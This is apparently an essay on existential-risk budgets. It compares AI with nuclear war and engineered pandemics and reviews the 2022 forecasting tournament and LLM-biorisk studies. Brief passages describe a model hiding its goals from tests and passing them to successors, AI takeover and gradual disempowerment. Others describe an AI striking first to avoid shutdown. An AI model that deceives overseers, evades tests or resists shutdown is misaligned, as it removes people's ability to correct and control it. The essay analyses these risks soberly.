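The risks of successive systems may also be linked. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord considers the possibility that a model secretly pursuing its own objectives while designing its successor could pass them on, so that a single failure could compromise every later system. Earlier systems would also have had a chance to hide the fault from later tests. The danger then looks more like a single transition, because the outcome depends largely on whether the first systems able to design their successors are safe. Ord also worries that a sudden jump in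 AI would deprive society of the warnings that gradual progress provides. People learned to manage cars and guns, for example, by encountering weaker versions first.

The spread of a technology can also turn a one-time risk into a permanent one. In 2018 Ord gave the example of biotechnology, where undergraduates in science competitions were using the gene-editing method CRISPR and gene drives, which spread altered genes through wild populations, within two years of their invention by leading laboratories. He thought the number of people able to misuse such tools was growing from a handful into the millions. If AI capable of causing a catastrophe spread in the same way, later developers could still cause one even if the first did not. With ten independent developers, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. With 100 developers, it is 63%.

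Growiec and Prettner doubt that a world with many AIs would last. Software is easy to copy, and a small advantage in intelligence could grow as a system gains more computing power and improves itself, so they expect one AI eventually to dominate the others. They also expect any AI takeover to be irreversible, but extinction might not follow until later, when a risk that had built up unnoticed causes a disaster or the AI acquires a new capability. Someone who counts permanent loss of control as the catastrophe would therefore place all the risk at the takeover, while someone who counts only extinction would have to spread part of it over the following years. An estimate of extinction risk that stops in 2100 could leave out many of the deaths caused by a takeover in 2090.

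### Gradual loss of human influence

AI could also take control without a decisive moment, through the slow handover of power that Ord mentions in his book. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, develops this idea, arguing that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and citizens. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to object.

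Growiec and Prettner describe the economic pressure behind such a change. A firm may prefer to keep people in charge of decisions, but its decisions will be slower and costlier, and it will lose business to firms that let AI decide. Armies face the same pressure and already use AI to identify targets. This can happen without any AI being hostile or any single firm wanting the result.

The yearly-risk formula fits gradual disempowerment badly because it treats each year as a fresh trial, so a safe year leaves the danger unchanged. A quiet year of gradual disempowerment may make things worse, because people have given up some of the influence they would need to reverse course. The risk would be low at first and rise as AI takes over more decisions. People would also have more time to notice and correct the problem, at least until the change became too hard to undo.

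In *AI Reference Classes* (2023), Freitas-Groff considers what happened to other species when humans appeared, and the evidence includes both patterns. Some large animals died out shortly after humans arrived, which resembles a single transition. Researchers expect some mammal species to disappear eventually under human domination, which is closer to a continuing risk.

AI's place in the ranking is more secure if its risk recurs. At 10% in every century, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 27% over three centuries and 65% over ten, compared with 0.3% and 1% for nuclear war. AI would rank above nuclear war over any period, including ten years, when the risks are 1% and 0.01%. But making AI safe only once is worth less if the risk recurs, and in the earlier table it was worth half as much. Lasting measures become more important, though their value is also limited if the risk stays high. In Thorstad's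 simple model with a 20% risk per century, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century from now on is worth only five-ninths of a century, while cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

Someone adding up existential risks who thinks both patterns are plausible can list AI twice, once for the transition and once for the years after it. If the transition carries a 10% risk over the next 30 years and each later year carries a 0.02% risk, the later years add about 1.4% over a century, and most of the AI risk comes from the transition. Over a thousand years, the later years add about 18%, more than the transition.

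## Risks that AI shares with war and disease

Some catastrophes would have more than one cause. A terrorist might use an AI model to design a virus, or two governments racing to build superintelligence might end up in a nuclear war. Anyone dividing total risk by cause has to count such an event under AI, under disease or war, or under both. The choice changes AI's share even if everyone agrees on how likely the event is.

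### What the published budgets do

Most risk budgets leave unclear which estimate includes the risks that AI shares with other causes. Ord gives separate estimates for unaligned AI and engineered pandemics but, as Aird complained, does not explain what the AI estimate covers. Readers therefore can't tell whether his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics includes those that someone could design only with AI.

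The 2022 tournament also asked about AI and disease separately. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, explains that forecasters estimated the chance that each hazard would be responsible for extinction. Extinction caused by a virus that an AI system released would therefore count under both. The tournament asked about particular routes to disaster too, such as laboratory escapes and attacks by states or other groups. Williams notes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that a deliberate release by an AI might fit none of these routes. That could help explain why the specialists gave much higher totals for engineered disease than the superforecasters did, although the two groups' forecasts for the separate routes were fairly similar.

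The Forecasting Research Institute describes the same forecast from its 2026 panel both as covering a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" and as covering an "AI-related" one. A nuclear war that grew out of an AI race would fit the second description much better than the first, and panelists disagreed about whether AI would play a part in every future catastrophe. MIT's survey of 272 experts, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists the misuse of AI in weapons as an AI risk, so an AI-designed pandemic would count as one there.

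### Three ways to assign a shared risk

One way to classify catastrophes that involve several hazards is to assign each to its immediate cause, meaning whatever directly kills people. Another is to count each catastrophe in full under every hazard that was necessary for it. A compromise is to split each joint risk equally between the hazards involved.

In an invented example, AI takeover has a 6% chance of destroying humanity, pandemics 3% and nuclear war 1%. Each figure is the chance that the hazard is what destroys humanity, so they add up to 10%. One percentage point of the pandemic risk depends on AI, and 0.2 points of the nuclear risk depend on an AI race.

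| Rule | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Sum of shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate cause | 6 points, 60% | 3 points, 30% | 1 point, 10% | 100% |
| Whatever was necessary | 7.2 points, 72% | 3 points, 30% | 1 point, 10% | 112% |
| Equal split | 6.6 points, 66% | 2.5 points, 25% | 0.9 points, 9% | 100% |

The immediate-cause rule is the easiest to apply, but it leaves out some of what AI safety work could prevent. The necessity rule shows how far the total risk would fall if the risk of AI takeover and AI's part in the other hazards disappeared, so it is better suited to spending decisions than to dividing the total among causes. Its shares add up to more than 100% because either AI safety or defence against disease could stop an AI-designed pandemic, and each gets full credit.

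Splitting a joint risk equally among its causes gives shares that add up to the total, but the shares don't measure how much risk a government or donor could remove. They also depend on how finely the budget divides the causes. If the nuclear war also required a dispute over Taiwan, and the budget listed that dispute as a separate hazard, AI's share of the joint risk would drop from a half to a third.

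AI ranks first under all three rules here, but different estimates could change that. If the risk were 2% from AI takeover and 3% from pandemics, with half of the pandemic risk depending on AI, pandemics would rank first by immediate cause. AI would still rank first under the other two rules, by 3.5% to 3% if the shared risk counted toward both causes and by 2.75% to 2.25% if it were split evenly between them.

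Comparing AI with war and disease depends on separating risks that need AI from those that merely involve it. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for instructions that are already in a textbook has used AI without needing it. The risk that needs AI is the difference between the estimated risk in a world where AI can help cause a catastrophe and in one where it can't, but few surveys collect both estimates.

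### How much pandemic risk might need AI

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. The participants then estimated the same risk under 13 scenarios in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots, reached some specified ability. If a model matched the best of several teams of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median rose to 1.5%. On those numbers, 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points, or 80% of the risk, would depend on AI.

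Most participants expected models to reach that mark after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, against an average of 22.1% for expert virologists answering questions in their own specialities.

The experts thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. First, developers would keep their most advanced models closed and guard them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules. Second, the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. Measured against the 0.3% baseline, AI's share of the risk would then seem to fall from about three-quarters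 to a quarter. The true drop would be smaller, because screening also stops attackers who don't use AI, which lowers the baseline too.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts and superforecasters gave similar answers. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the biology specialists' estimate of extinction from engineered disease was about 100 times the superforecasters'.

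The groups did part ways over a laboratory trial. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and let half of them use language models as well as the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the results with forecasts made beforehand:

| Novices who completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
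| --- | --- | --- |
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The models gave no measurable help, and the forecasters' median for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The earlier 0.3% is more surprising, because Parry and colleagues ran their survey after o3 had passed the virology mark. If the 2025 experts' reasoning was right, the estimate should have been near 1.5%. The two panels were different, but the later one was asked about a slightly broader event, which should have raised its figure. People may overrate a milestone while it is hypothetical, or discount it once an AI has reached it. Either way, the 80% looks too high as a measure of how much risk AI had added by 2025.

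The trial doesn't settle how much AI helps now, because it used models from the summer of 2025 and developers have released much stronger ones since. The forecasters said that if a later trial found 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without, they would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7%. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called research on the subject new and often speculative, and the dozen or more biosecurity experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* reached no consensus. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. It drew on a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute helped run, so it is not a fully independent check.

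A death toll of 100,000 is also far short of extinction, and the institute's threshold for a global catastrophe is about 8,000 times higher. AI that helps a novice make a known influenza virus may greatly increase the risk of an ordinary epidemic but hardly change the risk of one that isolated communities couldn't survive. AI that helps a well-funded laboratory invent a new pathogen might greatly increase the second risk but hardly change the first.

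If AI were necessary for 80% of the engineered-pandemic risk in these estimates, the necessity rule would count that portion as AI risk. AI's share of Ord's summed risk estimates would then rise from 53% to 67%. In the superforecasters' extinction estimates, it would rise by less than two percentage points, from 81%, because they put the risk from engineered disease at only 0.01%. The rule therefore has a larger effect when engineered pandemics make up more of the total estimated risk.

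### Whether an AI race makes war more likely

The evidence that AI risk overlaps with the risk of war comes from an argument, not a survey. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China would carry three dangers: losing the race, setting off a war, and losing control of the AI. They see several ways the race could lead to war.

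An AI arms race would speed up the automation of armed forces and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Some nuclear states might even hand launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system for retaliating after a first strike. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two rival governments could each conclude that they would win a war.

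The gravest danger is that a country afraid of falling behind might attack a rival that seemed close to superintelligence while it still could. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack, and some theorists think advanced AI could destroy that ability. In an interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Rodriguez lists three ways this could happen: finding and destroying every enemy weapon at once, disabling the networks that control them, or building much better missile defences. Even a mistaken fear of losing the ability to strike back could make leaders quick to launch their weapons.

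Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that countries would fight over superintelligence. Politicians may dismiss it as science fiction, and so not fight over it. Destroying a rival's AI programme may be impossible, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues that simple countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from a superintelligence, and other critics expect spies to erase any lead quickly. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and might do so again to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage.

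Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite lesson from the same dangers, arguing in 2024 that the United States should race hard because a comfortable lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. This plan works only if China does not attack first and the American government uses its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues doubt both. They also question whether a race exists yet, citing ÓhÉigeartaigh, who argues that American-linked groups created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. If so, much of the added war risk is still avoidable, though the story could provoke such a race.

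None of this yields a probability, and Rendall and colleagues think the effects of superintelligence on international relations are very hard to predict. Forecasts from a survey of nuclear specialists by Open Nuclear Network (2024) allow a rough calculation for one case, Taiwan, where an AI race could add to tension because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The specialists put the chance of a Chinese invasion at 25% and the risk of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045 at 5%. If the race raised the chance of an invasion to 35%, and an invasion doubled the chance of a catastrophe, the 5% risk would become 5.4%. The race would then account for about 7% of the nuclear risk through Taiwan. Automated weapons and fear of a first strike would add to this, and could matter more.

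An AI race would also raise the risk of AI takeover by leaving less time for safety research. The same rivalry therefore increases the risks of both war and AI takeover, and a treaty that ended it would lower both. Someone who compares AI safety and nuclear arms control as separate items would miss this connection.

### Risks that AI could lower

AI could also make other catastrophes less likely. It might speed up vaccine development, spot outbreaks early and help inspectors verify arms control agreements. Rendall and colleagues add that machines may be less prone than people to the misjudgements that start wars. The World Economic Forum (2026) is supporting an AI platform meant to help deliver vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new virus, a target the G7 has endorsed.

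Fortune (2023) reports simulations by Airfinity, a company that models disease, in which better preparation reduced the risk of another pandemic comparable to Covid by up to 71%, with vaccine speed the most important factor. The figure covers every kind of preparation, with or without AI, and a pandemic comparable to Covid would be far smaller than an existential one.

None of the main risk budgets has a separate entry for AI's potential to reduce other risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* comes closest. It adds a tiny amount of natural risk for a year's delay to superintelligence, which in effect counts avoiding that risk as a small benefit of AI.

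Estimates of other risks may already include some of the reduction expected from AI. In the 2022 tournament, as Williams reports, teams noted that the historical rate of natural epidemics killing over 1% of humanity implied a 20–24% chance of another by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3.63% and the specialists' was 8.14%. Most forecasters put the risk below the historical rate, and the reason they gave most often was progress in medicine and other technology. Nobody separated AI's contribution from that of antibiotics or better hospitals, so lowering these figures further to account for AI could count the same benefit twice.

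The 2026 panel offers a rough test of whether experts expect AI to reduce other risks, because its members gave forecasts for both slow and rapid AI progress. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from all causes and 10% from AI, which leaves 5 points for everything else. With slow progress, AI's 2% was roughly 30% of the total, which leaves a little under 5 points. If the experts expected rapid AI to make the world much safer from war and disease, the remainder should have been clearly smaller in the rapid case. These are differences between medians, so they could hide a modest reduction in other risks. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed experts on AI's benefits, in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert there expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to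 kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI advances rapidly, compared with 1.65 million if it advances slowly. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would be the main reason for fewer deaths, since poverty and weak health systems keep the toll high.

A budget can include the benefit by comparing the total risk with and without advanced AI. In the invented budget, removing AI would leave 2 points of pandemic risk and 0.8 of nuclear risk, so AI adds 7.2 points to the total. Now suppose that pandemic risk would be 3 points without AI-made vaccines. The total without AI would then be 3.8 points, and AI's net contribution would be 6.2 points, or 62% of the 10-point total. If AI were responsible for all of Airfinity's 71% reduction, pandemic risk would be 6.9 points without it, and AI's net contribution would fall to 2.3 points. Even on that very generous assumption, AI would add more risk than it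 removed.

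## Asking a panel: the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's risk budget is one person's judgement. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to assemble a risk budget from many people's judgements through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the others were experts, mostly in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general.

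Published accounts disagree on how many superforecasters and experts took part. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams gives the reverse. Williams must be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI.

### How the organisers ran it

Over four stages, participants forecast alone, argued in teams and then read what other teams had written. Each team kept a shared page with the arguments for its median forecast and the best arguments for higher and lower ones. The published medians come from the final stage, after everyone had had a chance to revise their forecasts. The organisers paid for accuracy and gave prizes for well-argued reasons.

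The organisers asked about global catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in separate surveys before and after the tournament, with no discussion or written reasons. The funders worried that discussing in detail how an engineered pathogen could kill everyone might help somebody do it. Only seven of the 14 biology experts answered the second survey, which supplies the published figures. The organisers left out extinction from climate change altogether because climate experts thought it extremely unlikely.

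Rewarding accuracy is easy when a question has an answer within a few years. For questions that would resolve by 2030, the organisers used a standard scoring rule, which gives forecasters a better score the more probability they assigned to what actually happened. This doesn't work for questions about 2100, because the answers come too late and nobody could be paid after an extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

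For later dates the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and they scored higher the closer those predictions were. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but predicts a median of 0.5% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so this person would score very well regardless of their own 5% forecast. The hope is that careful people who can't coordinate will do best by working out what other careful people would conclude from the evidence.

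Hadshar reports some evidence that people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers are also good at short-range forecasting, though nobody knows whether the link holds for forecasts decades ahead. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, writes in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that scoring people on these predictions gave them an incentive for groupthink. It may also have discouraged them from using evidence that is hard to put into words.

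The best predictors of other people's views gave lower risks for every hazard. These are the medians for AI by 2100, for everyone and for the fifth of each group with the highest reciprocal scores:

| Group | Global catastrophe | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (29–30) | 12% | 3% |
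| Top fifth of AI experts (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

Counting only the top scorers would cut the superforecasters' extinction figure to about a quarter and the AI experts' to about a twelfth. The scoring could produce this pattern by itself, so it may not be a reason to trust the lower numbers. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. If people generally assume that others think as they do, anyone with an unusual view will tend to predict others' forecasts badly and so score poorly, whether or not the view is correct. Superforecasters also beat the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

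### What the two groups forecast

The table gives the medians for 2100. Each hazard has its own domain experts, so their figures come from different people in each row.

| Hazard | Global catastrophe, superforecasters | Global catastrophe, domain experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
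| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Total, asked separately | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Both groups ranked AI first for extinction risk, although the AI experts' estimate was eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons second, and the domain experts engineered pathogens. Williams writes that every group thought disease the least likely of the three human-made hazards to cause extinction, but the experts' medians contradict this. The discrepancy matters little, because the pathogen median comes from only seven people and the nuclear one from 13.

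Superforecasters ranked nuclear war as the most likely cause of mass death, while domain experts ranked AI first. The experts' ranking also depended on the date. Nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear war causing mass death by 2030 at 1%, about three times the 0.35% that AI experts gave for AI. For extinction by 2030, the two risks tied at 0.02%. By 2050, the experts gave AI the higher probability of causing either outcome.

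The Forecasting Research Institute says the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Measured in percentage points, the gap between them is widest for AI, for both catastrophe and extinction. The gap for nuclear war is narrowest only for extinction, and only if natural pathogens are excluded. Measured as ratios, the extinction gaps for AI and nuclear weapons are similar, at about eightfold and sevenfold, while the gap for engineered disease is by far the largest, at 100-fold.

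The nuclear forecasts for 2030 show where much of that disagreement lies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in one event. The nuclear experts gave 4.5%, though only four of them answered. The experts' estimate was twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and 20 times as high for extinction. So the two groups nearly agreed on whether somebody would use a bomb but disagreed about how far the damage would go. The institute suspects that nuclear winter explains the difference.

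Disease follows the same pattern. The teams did discuss the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of people, which the experts put at 10.25% and the superforecasters at 4%. The 100-fold gap appears only in their estimates of extinction. For AI, the experts' catastrophe figure is already nearly six times the superforecasters', and the gap hardly widens for extinction. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how likely an AI disaster is, but with pathogens they disagree mostly about whether anyone would survive one.

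AI's share of the total varies with the group, the outcome and the method:

| AI's share | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe, AI line ÷ stated total | 24% | 60% |
| Catastrophe, AI line ÷ sum of lines | 27% | 50% |
| Extinction, AI line ÷ stated total | 38% | 50% |
| Extinction, AI line ÷ sum of lines | 81% | 66% |

The domain experts' estimates of catastrophe risk from individual causes add up to almost 24%, more than their 20% estimate for the total. This can easily happen when a different group estimates each cause. The sums also understate some risk, because the results give estimates for natural disasters such as asteroids only from superforecasters, and those estimates are tiny.

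Participants also forecast when humans would go extinct, and Williams gives a median year of 15,000 for superforecasters and 6261 for experts. If the risk stayed at the rate implied by their forecasts for 2100, which were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the chance of extinction would reach one half around the year 7400 for superforecasters and 2900 for experts. Both medians are later than that, so both groups seem to have expected the risk to fall after this century, as the time-of-perils argument requires. Some of the teams debated that argument by name.

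### Where the participants would put the money

The organisers asked participants, before and after the tournament, how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the hazards. They also asked how participants would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share on every question in both surveys, except that the superforecasters' final answer on the $50 billion put nuclear risk first and AI second.

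Hadshar suggests that superforecasters thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall, but that AI was underfunded at current spending levels. The wording of the questions may also explain the answers. The $10,000 question was about existential risk and the $50 billion question was about catastrophic risk, and the superforecasters ranked AI first for extinction and nuclear war first for mass death. Under either explanation, a person can put the risk from AI well under 1% and still want additional money to go to reducing it.

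### The arguments the teams exchanged

Many sceptics of AI risk doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. They argued that making existing models bigger would not be enough without new breakthroughs, that earlier predictions of human-level AI had failed, and that criminals and governments would attack AI systems and slow them down. The other side replied that recent progress had been faster than experts had predicted, and that a system able to improve itself could advance very quickly.

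Teams also argued about how and why an AI would do so much harm. Some thought it would have no ill will, or would look for resources in space, where they are far more plentiful. Others thought it might strike first to stop people shutting it down, or that several AIs might fight over resources with humans caught in between. Sceptics expected governments to keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious, while their opponents expected people to hand the systems over anyway because AI would run them much more efficiently.

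A survey after the tournament asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. This helps to separate disagreement about when AGI will arrive from other disagreements. The estimates in the first row below are lower than the main results because they cover only the people who answered this survey.

| Chance of extinction from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
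| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The gap between the two groups shrank by about a third once both assumed the same arrival date for AGI, so they disagreed about more than when it would arrive. The gap shrank much more when the period ran to 2200, which suggests the superforecasters expected any danger from AGI to take longer to play out. The ratios are rough because the rows compare medians and the wording about extinction differed slightly between them.

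On nuclear war, the teams mainly disagreed about how to estimate the probability of something that has hardly ever happened. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Nuclear weapons had never killed a tenth of humanity, so many people started from zero. Some used the "rule of three", under which one can be about 95% confident that an event that has not happened in n years has a yearly rate below 3/n. For 77 years, that limit is 3.9% a year, too high to be much help. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years, then had to guess how often such a use would lead to a catastrophe.

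Forecasters with higher estimates of nuclear risk gave more weight to near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. That approach requires a list of near misses, some of which may still be secret, and a guess at how close each came to war. Forecasters also disagreed about whether Russia's war in Ukraine made 2022 unusually dangerous or only made it feel that way. Some discounted the research on nuclear winter because many of its researchers have campaigned for arms control, though one team admitted it couldn't tell whether the science had led to the campaigning or the other way round.

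The teams' discussions of biological weapons centered on whether anyone would want to use them. Many forecasters thought these weapons were too hard to aim to be worth using instead of bombs and bullets. Others pointed to states that want a deterrent but have no nuclear weapons, and to groups that want to kill everyone. The biology experts' median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, lower than the superforecasters', yet they gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. They may have been thinking of accidents or of the decades after 2050. The median could also be zero even if a minority were very worried.

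### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers offered money for persuading others, but four months of discussion moved neither group much. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. That is easier when a forecast is too far off for anyone to be embarrassed by the result. They note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

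The format probably made things worse. McCluskey thought 59 questions were far too many and would have preferred to focus on a few, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. By his account, the useful discussion was over in a couple of weeks, but the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. Other participants, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, described waiting a week or more for replies and working with about a dozen mostly anonymous participants. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. On the AI extinction question, superforecasters outnumbered AI experts by about three to one, which McCluskey thinks put mild pressure on the experts to conform.

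McCluskey does report that the AI experts and superforecasters ended slightly closer together on AI risk. Since the superforecasters became more sceptical, the experts must have lowered their estimates by more. The biggest shift he describes was in the experts' forecast of the computing cost of the largest AI experiment, which they cut from $10 billion to $180 million. That may have been a mistake, because by the time he wrote, an estimate for a single planned Anthropic model had already reached $150 million.

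McCluskey changed his mind most about extinction from hazards that humans do not cause. He raised his estimate from 0.01% to 2%, five times the superforecasters' median for AI, after another participant pointed out that an alien invasion would count and the organisers agreed. Few others took the idea seriously, so it barely changed the medians. But it shows that estimates for a catch-all category can vary widely when forecasters have not agreed on what it includes.

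### Who was on the panel, and how they answered

The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and through notices such as *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* on the EA Forum. About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has taken AI risk seriously for years, so these ties may have raised the experts' AI figures, but they don't easily explain the rest of their answers. A commenter noted that the nuclear experts put extinction at 0.55%, which is 5.5 times the figure given by Ord, who helped to found the movement, even though his figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe from nuclear war.

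Eight of the 14 biology experts were graduate students, and McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial knowledge of machine learning. He thought the experts knew more than journalists or politicians, but perhaps not much more.

The question format may have affected the size of the estimates. In a survey of the public that the organisers ran alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10 million, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Percentages seem to draw people towards the numbers they meet in daily life, between 1 and 99. A staff member at the institute said this probably affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts had already thought about the subject and the superforecasters were used to small probabilities. Nobody tested this. If the format inflated the estimates for every hazard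 by the same factor, the ranking and the shares would not change. The ranking could change if the format affected some hazards more than others, for instance because people had a firm figure in mind for AI but were making one up for pathogens.

The individual answers behind these medians varied enormously. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the participants' answers into yearly risks, leaving out zeros. When these are converted back to cover the whole period up to 2100, the lowest answer for extinction from AI is about 1 in 100 billion, and 5% of the answers are below about 1 in a million. The AI experts' median is about 30,000 times that one-in-a-million figure. The published confidence intervals are much narrower. For the superforecasters' total extinction risk, the top of the interval is only about twice the bottom. These intervals measure how precisely the survey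 located the middle of the group, not how unsure each person was or how far apart their answers were.

Some participants answered exactly zero, which, taken literally, means that no evidence could change their minds. These zeros barely affect a median, because a zero and a one-in-a-million answer both count as below the middle. But a single zero reduces a geometric mean, the multiplicative average that some analysts prefer for small probabilities, to zero. Anyone who uses a geometric mean therefore has to drop or replace the zeros, which requires deciding what those participants meant.

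### The 2025 check on accuracy

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved (the higher count presumably treats different end dates as separate questions). The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the outcomes with the forecasts, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

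| What AI did | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups had expected 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made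 them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. General optimism about technology would explain both results, so the experts' better AI forecasts don't necessarily show special insight into AI.

The two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap too small to distinguish from chance, while a sample of the educated public did far worse. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, which is good evidence for using medians. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming nothing will change and assuming the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who always predicts that nothing will happen looks accurate until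 something does, so a few uneventful years are a poor test of anyone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found no correlation between accuracy and concern about extinction. At least on the questions that have resolved, the superforecasters' record is therefore not a reason to prefer their lower estimates. The result doesn't support the experts' higher estimates either.

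The errors about AI affect the ranking only through timing. When superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their extinction figure for AI rose from 0.225% to 1%, about 13 times their figure for nuclear war, so AI would still rank above nuclear war for extinction, by a wider margin. For mass death, AI would pass nuclear war if the superforecasters' 2.13% rose by a factor of 1.9. Assuming AGI by 2070 raised their extinction figure by a factor of more than four. They weren't asked a comparable question about mass death, so the same increase may not apply, but nuclear war's first place there is the result that faster AI progress would be most likely to overturn.

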